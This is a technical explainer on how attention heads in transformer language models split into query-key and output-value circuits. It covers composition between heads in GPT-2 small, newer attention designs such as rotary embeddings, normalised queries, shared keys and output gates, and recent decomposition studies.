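The weights do contain evidence of this connection, if one multiplies the S-inhibition head's OV matrix by the name mover's QK matrix instead of the unembedding. Elhage's group had proposed a composition score for such pairs:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}^\top W_{QK} \rVert}{\lVert W_{OV} \rVert \, \lVert W_{QK} \rVert}$$

Here the norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high score means the later head reads from the directions the earlier head writes to. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that this score was mostly noise in GPT-2 small, where pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

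Splitting each matrix with the singular value decomposition gave a clearer signal. The decomposition expresses a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. One component of L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 that was five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two components that stood out.

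Merullo and colleagues tested these components by deleting them and measuring inhibition, which they defined as L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the best-scoring component from a single head usually reduced inhibition by 7–14%, although it made little difference in L7H3. When they kept only that component in each S-inhibition head, inhibition fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the component with the largest singular value, it fell to 0.04. L9H9's inhibition therefore depends more on the best-scoring component than on the direction in which these heads write most strongly.

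The weights show that L8H10 and L9H9 are connected, but which name L9H9 avoids depends on the sign of L8H10's signal, and that sign depends on what L8H10 reads. Merullo and colleagues replaced L8H10's output with multiples of the vector that its best-scoring component writes. Negative multiples made L9H9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and positive multiples made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct.

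In ordinary text, the S-inhibition heads are often active in lists, where they attend from a comma to earlier items. They seem to help prevent repetition, as L10H7 does, but by turning a copying head's attention away from the repeated word instead of lowering that word's logit.

Merullo and colleagues also searched for unknown connections to L9H9, and the strongest was with L8H3. L8H3 also scores 0% on the copying test, and removing its strongest component barely affects inhibition. They had to run the model to learn more, and found that L8H3 attends strongly from "eating" to an earlier "pork", but much less from "drinking", so it may direct L9H9 towards words that would fit. Their attempts to steer L9H9 with L8H3's output gave inconsistent results. They conclude that one "can not yet identify function directly from the weights", although the weights show where to look.

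The method also requires a fixed QK matrix. Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the query and key weight matrices no longer combine into one fixed matrix.

### When the output-value weights are enough

There are cases where the OV table settles the sign of a head's direct effect whatever the head attends to. If $m_{wt}$ is the table's entry for output $w$ and source $t$, the head changes the gap between the logits of $w$ and another token $v$ by

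$$\sum_j A_{ij} \left( m_{w t_j} - m_{v t_j} \right)$$

The weights are never negative and sum to one, so this is a weighted average of the differences in brackets and must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. If the difference is between 1 and 4 for every token in the text, the head favours $w$ over $v$ by at least 1, whatever its attention pattern. This is exact in a one-layer model and approximate in deeper ones, where a source position holds more than its own token.

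A copying head doesn't meet this condition when both candidates appear in the text. Reading "Mary" favours "Mary" and reading "John" favours "John", so the differences have opposite signs, as they do for a suppressing head. The OV weights alone therefore determine the sign only for heads that favour the same one of two words whatever they read, and where these heads attend matters least. For copying and suppressing heads, we also need the QK circuit that selects the source. For S-inhibition heads, we need the QK circuits of the later heads that use their output.

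## Where one head no longer has one pair of roles

Describing each head by one QK role and one OV role is exact only in a one-layer model with the simplest kind of attention. Depth, newer attention designs and heads with several functions all complicate this description. For example, the S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, so the weights that determine where a name mover attends are spread over several heads.

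### How earlier heads affect later ones

Suppose that, before a later head reads the stream, an earlier head has added the vector $g_i$ at the destination and $g_j$ at the source. Ignoring layer normalisation, the later head's score becomes

$$(x_i + g_i)^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + g_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + g_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j + g_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j$$

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition by where the earlier head's output enters:

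- **Q-composition** changes the later head's query and adds the term $g_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$.
- **K-composition** changes its key and adds $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,g_j$.
- **V-composition** changes its value, so that the head moves $W_{OV}(x_j + g_j)$ instead of $W_{OV}\,x_j$.

Q- and K-composition change a head's attention pattern, while V-composition changes the content it moves. The S-inhibition heads use Q-composition. The heads that erase L0H2's output in GELU-4L use V-composition, because they read that output through their values and write its negative.

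Induction heads use K-composition. If an earlier head attends entirely to the previous token, it writes $g_j = W_{OV}^{g}\,x_{j-1}$ at position $j$, and the added term is

$$x_i^\top \left( W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{g} \right) x_{j-1}$$

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before the source, as induction requires. It contains the QK matrix of one head and the OV matrix of another. In some two-layer models, an earlier head attends slightly further back, presumably so that later heads can match more than one preceding token.

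V-composition has a simpler structure because it doesn't pass through a softmax. If the earlier head has attention pattern $A^g$, its contribution to the later head's output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV} \sum_m A^{g}_{jm}\,W_{OV}^{g}\,x_m = \sum_m \left(A A^{g}\right)_{im} \left(W_{OV} W_{OV}^{g}\right) x_m$$

This has the same form as the output of a single head with the pattern $AA^g$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV}W_{OV}^g$, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that attends to the token two positions back. Signs multiply too, so if both OV matrices reverse the vector for "love", their product restores it, and two heads that each suppress the word form a virtual head that copies it.

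GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair defines a virtual head. Elhage and colleagues speculate that virtual heads matter more in large models than in the small ones they studied. In the two-layer model they examined most closely, only K-composition was significant, and it linked one first-layer head to a few second-layer heads. They later corrected an error that a software bug had introduced into their diagram of these links. Their experiment with frozen attention gives separate evidence that V-composition contributed little.

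When heads compose, each head's $W_{QK}$ still computes its scores and its $W_{OV}$ still transforms the source. But if we trace a later head's QK circuit back to the tokens, it includes the OV matrices of earlier heads, so the rule that selects the source depends on a path through several heads.

### Newer attention layers

The formulas so far describe the attention layers of GPT-2. Developers have since changed several parts of this design, and the changes affect the two circuits differently.

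#### Rotary positions

Rotary position embeddings, which Llama uses, turn successive pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. Only the difference between the two positions affects the dot product, so for a distance $\tau$ between destination and source the QK matrix becomes

$$W_{QK}(\tau) = W_Q^\top R_\tau W_K$$

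where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for that distance. Suppose a head has queries and keys of length 2, and a certain query and key are both $(1, 0)$. If each token of distance adds 30 degrees, their dot product is 1 at distance 0, 0.5 at distance 2, 0 at distance 3 and −1 at distance 6. The same pair of words can therefore attract attention at one distance and repel it at another.

Describing such a head requires a separate QK table for each distance. The OV circuit becomes slightly simpler because the model no longer adds position vectors to the stream that the values are computed from.

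#### Normalised queries and keys

Some models, including the Qwen3 family, also rescale each query and key to a standard length before taking the dot product. Apart from learned scaling factors, the score is then

$$s_{ij} = \sqrt{d_h}\;\frac{(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j)}{\lVert W_Q x_i \rVert \, \lVert W_K x_j \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, so with $d_h = 64$ the score lies between −8 and 8 before the learned scaling. The score is no longer bilinear, because doubling the query no longer doubles it.

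This matters when we divide a query into parts. Suppose the key is $(1, 0)$ and the query is the sum of $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$. The second part is perpendicular to the key and would add nothing to an ordinary dot product. With normalisation, it lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.6 because it increases the query's length from 3 to 5. Dividing by the query's length scales the scores of all sources equally, so it only makes the attention sharper or more even. A key's length affects only one source's score, so normalising it can change which source receives the most attention.

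After a run, the lengths are known, so we can still divide each score exactly among the parts of the query and key. But to predict the effect of removing a part, we have to recompute the lengths. The values don't pass through this step, so the QK and OV circuits remain separate.

#### Shared keys and values

A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which takes up a lot of memory. Grouped-query attention reduces this by letting several heads share one set. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 heads per layer in eight groups of four. Each head $h$ keeps its own query and output matrices and shares the other two with its group $g$:

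$$W_{QK}^{h} = (W_Q^{h})^\top W_K^{g}, \qquad W_{OV}^{h} = W_O^{h}\,W_V^{g}$$

Every head still has its own pair of circuits, but the pairs within a group are no longer independent. All the heads in the group extract the same 128 numbers from a source, so anything $W_V^g$ discards is lost to all of them. Two heads can still do opposite things with those numbers, for example if they have the same query matrix and opposite output matrices.

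Sharing also complicates experiments. Replacing a stored value changes what four heads write, so the result doesn't show any one head's OV role. To isolate a head, a researcher has to change its mixture of values after it has applied its attention weights.

#### Output gates

An output gate multiplies a head's mixture of values by numbers computed from the destination, typically between 0 and 1. Qwen3-Next, released in 2025, has such gates. If $\gamma_i$ is the list of gate values at destination $i$, the head's output becomes

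$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; W_O\,\text{diag}(\gamma_i)\,W_V\,x_j$$

where $\text{diag}(\gamma_i)$ multiplies each entry of the value by its own gate. The matrix applied to the source now depends on the destination.

This removes the restriction that made an ordinary head raise "keep in bay" along with "keep in mind". Suppose that when a head reads "keep", one entry of the value adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and another adds 4 to the logit of "bay". The head gives "keep" 0.6 of its attention from "in" and 0.5 from "at", as before:

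| Destination | Gates for the two entries | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| "at" | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.15 | 1.80 |

The gates can even determine whether a head copies a token or suppresses it. If one entry of the value raises the logit of "love" and another lowers it, the gates can make the head copy "love" at one destination and suppress it at the next, even with the same attention weight. Neither a single OV table nor an attention pattern can describe this.

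A simpler gate has one value for the whole head. It scales the output without changing its direction, so each source still has a fixed effect up to a positive factor. Such a gate lets a head write almost nothing without having to attend to a sink. Of the four designs, only the gate with a separate value for each entry undermines the split between selecting a source and transforming it. The other three change how we calculate a head's QK and OV circuits, but the QK circuit still selects the source and the OV circuit still transforms it.

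### Several directions in one head

A head in GPT-2 has none of these additions, but it may still have more than one function. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for separate functions with the singular value decomposition, which Merullo and colleagues had used to trace signals between heads. Applied to a QK matrix, it divides the attention score into a sum:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot a_k)\,(b_k \cdot x_j)$$

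Each component $k$ compares one direction in the destination's vector with one direction in the source's.

Ahmad and colleagues gave every component in GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs a mask between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the sentences about Mary and John, removing 91% of the components lowered accuracy from 79% to 70%.

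They describe three QK components of the name mover L9H6, each with a different function. One gives a very high score to the first token of any text. Another separates names and objects, which score 3.5 on average, from action words such as "went" and "gave", which score −4.4. The third favours names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one example, it gives "Kevin" 5.2 at the first mention and 2.1 at the second.

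In L9H9, another name mover, one component scores repeated names 2.3 points lower than first mentions, so the S-inhibition heads may not be the only reason name movers avoid the repeated name.

L9H1 has the reverse arrangement, with one function spread over several components. Ahmad and colleagues tested it on prompts such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where the next two digits should be higher than 14. Two components gave the relevant year digits the highest score in at least 99.8% of prompts, and three others did so in 73% to 82%. A sixth did so in 91% of prompts, but its mask was close to zero, so selecting the right token was evidently not enough to make a component necessary.

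These descriptions come from scores on example prompts, and the masks show only that a component helps preserve the model's predictions. *Beyond Components* runs its causal tests on OV components in other heads, mainly L9H7, L10H9 and L11H8, using prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should continue with "he".

An OV component reads one number from the head's mixture and writes a fixed vector multiplied by that number. In L10H9, for example, one component writes along a direction that favours "she" and "her". Its number averages 0.65 when the subject is a woman and −0.27 when the subject is a man, so it promotes these words for women and suppresses them for men. In L9H7, one component favours "he" and "his", and another favours "they" and "their".

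Ahmad and colleagues replaced these numbers with their averages for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. They also tried multiplying the change:

| Multiplier | "he" changed to "she" | "she" changed to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The paper reports that the intervention reverses pronouns with perfect accuracy, but it does so in both directions only when amplified. At normal strength, the components account for most of the preference for "he" over "she". In prompts about women, the gap between the right and wrong pronouns shrinks from 2.8 to 1.0, but the model usually still prefers "she", so other parts of the model must also support it.

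The strongest component is not necessarily the most useful. One component in L11H7 has a singular value of 22, more than twice that of any component above, and writes strongly towards "herself" and "her". But its number is almost the same for men and women, 0.76 and 0.77, and its mask is close to zero. Someone reading only the OV weights would probably take it for the main source of the model's information about gender.

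The decomposition assigns the two roles to units smaller than the head, but these units don't work as independent heads. The head sums the QK components before a single softmax, so all the OV components read the same mixture of sources. A head can move both gender and number from "Mary", but it can't use separate attention weights to take gender from one word and number from another. The method also forces the directions to be perpendicular, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge having no formal reason to expect each direction to match a function.

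Other researchers choose directions based on the features that heads pass to each other. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) traced the features that GPT-2's heads use to communicate in the sentences about Mary and John, and found details of redundant paths that earlier studies had missed. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) developed methods for finding low-dimensional features that one part of a model writes into a token and a head then uses to compute its attention.

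### Dividing a score among pairs of features

Singular directions come from a head's weights alone. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, instead start from features that sparse autoencoders find in the residual stream. Suppose that feature $a$ has strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$ and points along the vector $d_a$. The stream is the sum of these feature vectors plus a constant and an error. Multiplying out the attention score gives one term for each pair of features:

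$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, \left( d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b \right) + \text{terms with the constant or the error}$$

When feature $a$ is present at the destination and feature $b$ at the source, a large positive term increases the destination's attention to the source, and a negative term reduces it.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model than GPT-2. One text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature at the end of the text interacts with a feature at "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Separately, a feature for names of aunts and uncles interacts with the same feature at the source. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the contributions to the score are:

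| | Source feature: follows "Mary" | Source feature: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Destination feature: "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| Destination feature: name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 2 |

The total is 5. A single QK component couldn't produce this table, because each entry would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column, and the zeros would then make at least one of the other entries zero. So the head needs at least two components. Kamath and colleagues found several other interactions, including a general tendency to attend to names.

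They tested the method on a similar text that ends in "Aunt" and should continue with "Sally". At "Sally", they removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from only the key inputs of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect, evidently because some heads otherwise compensate when others stop attending.

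#### Heads that detect agreement and disagreement

Another experiment shows that the OV circuit may need to carry very little of the answer. The model had to say either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. One group of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" when the colour was right. Another group, which they call discordance heads, did so when the colour was wrong.

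Both groups read similar features of "banana", but the OV circuits of the concordance heads write a feature for a plausible property, while those of the discordance heads write one for a discordant statement. The content of "banana" barely distinguishes the two cases, so the answer depends on which group attends to it. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted attention from one group to the other and changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23 and 18 + 6 = 23.

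Here the split between the circuits holds well, with the QK circuit checking for agreement and the OV circuit reporting the result. The OV side fits the same scheme at the level of features. The influence of a source feature $a$ on a later feature $b$ through a head is

$$A_{ij} \times f_a(j)\, f_b(i)\, \left( d_b^\top W_{OV}\, d_a \right)$$

which replaces the unembedding vector in the formula for logits with the vector of a feature.

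However, the method explains attention scores rather than attention weights, and Kamath and colleagues still have to look for competition between sources by hand. Rotary position embeddings also add information that no feature in the residual stream represents. The labels apply to the prompts the researchers studied, and the researchers expect the same heads to do other things on other prompts.

### Functions spread over several heads

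A model can also spread one function over several heads, which researchers at Anthropic call attention superposition. They have made this problem one of their priorities, although Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe their results in *Progress on Attention* as preliminary. For such functions, dividing each head into smaller parts isn't enough, because the relevant parts must also be grouped across heads.

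*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore decomposes the weights of a whole layer at once. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. Training selects pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input. The model must still make nearly the same predictions when an adversarial procedure removes the other pieces in the most damaging combination. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, so a single piece can affect several heads.

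They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They examined the second layer most closely and found that it used 15 query pieces, 48 key pieces, 226 value pieces and 97 output pieces. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. Each pair's contribution varies with the distance between tokens because the model uses rotary position embeddings.

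#### One query-key function in several heads

One query piece and one key piece are needed on almost every token. In several heads at once, their interaction is strong between nearby tokens and weak or negative between tokens farther apart. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. By the usual method, only L1H1 would have been labeled a previous-token head.

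The OV circuits of these heads mostly read from different parts of the residual stream. This may let the layer move more information from the preceding token than one head could. The differences from random matrices were small, though, and Bushnaq and colleagues treat them only as weak evidence.

L1H1 gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and it also has other functions. The same query piece interacts with another key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, again in several heads.

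#### Overlapping roles with similar content

A different query piece responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with two key pieces. One key piece responds to "it", and the other mainly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3 and also appear in L1H5. They help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there is", and both respond to "it is". The detection is crude, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

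When either of the two key pieces is needed at a token, the same four value pieces on the OV side are the most likely to be needed at that token too. A fifth value piece is needed mainly with the key piece for "there". Each of these value pieces is spread across more than one head, so the information may travel through several heads.

This evidence is weaker than the removal experiment, because it shows which pieces are needed at the same tokens, not that one supplies content for the other. Bushnaq and colleagues also haven't traced what later layers do with the information. If the result holds in larger models, the split between scores and content applies to these pieces rather than to whole heads. Each piece reads from one direction and writes to one, but it may act in many heads. QK pieces still affect only scores, and value and output pieces still affect only content. But they no longer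 pair one-to-one, since two QK interactions can share the same content and one QK interaction can move different content in different heads.

The head still matters for one step, the softmax. Each head applies its own, so the same interaction can dominate the attention in L1H3 but be outweighed by other interactions in L1H5.

### Training heads with readable values

All these methods look for structure in a finished model. *Legible-by-Construction* proposes to build it in during training, by passing each entry of the value through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

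$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\;\text{sigmoid}\left(W_V\,x_j\right)$$

Each entry can then detect how strongly a feature is present at the source. Additional training penalties encourage these detectors to be off for most tokens and to avoid intermediate values. In the designs that the paper highlights, between 44% and 62% of the entries became selective detectors. Some detected abstract nouns, words about people or the ends of clauses, but only about half of the selective detectors had a clear meaning.

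The design lets us read what a head detects but not what it writes. An earlier version constrained the output by tying it to the vocabulary, so that one could read off the words each head promoted. That version failed because the values became constant regardless of the text, so the final design leaves $W_O$ unconstrained.

Models predicted text less well when every head used these readable values. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, perplexity rose from 109.4 in an ordinary model to between 146.2 and 209.6, depending on the penalties. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the right word, so lower is better. With only half of the heads changed, the best version reached 110.0. These models had 125 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

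The sigmoid makes the OV circuit non-linear, so we can no longer multiply $W_O$ and $W_V$ into one matrix. The QK and OV circuits remain separate because each source's contribution per unit of attention still depends only on that source. Each detector also writes along its own direction. But a detector for "love" never has a negative value, so whether the head copies or suppresses the word depends on the direction $W_O$ gives that detector, which training does not constrain.
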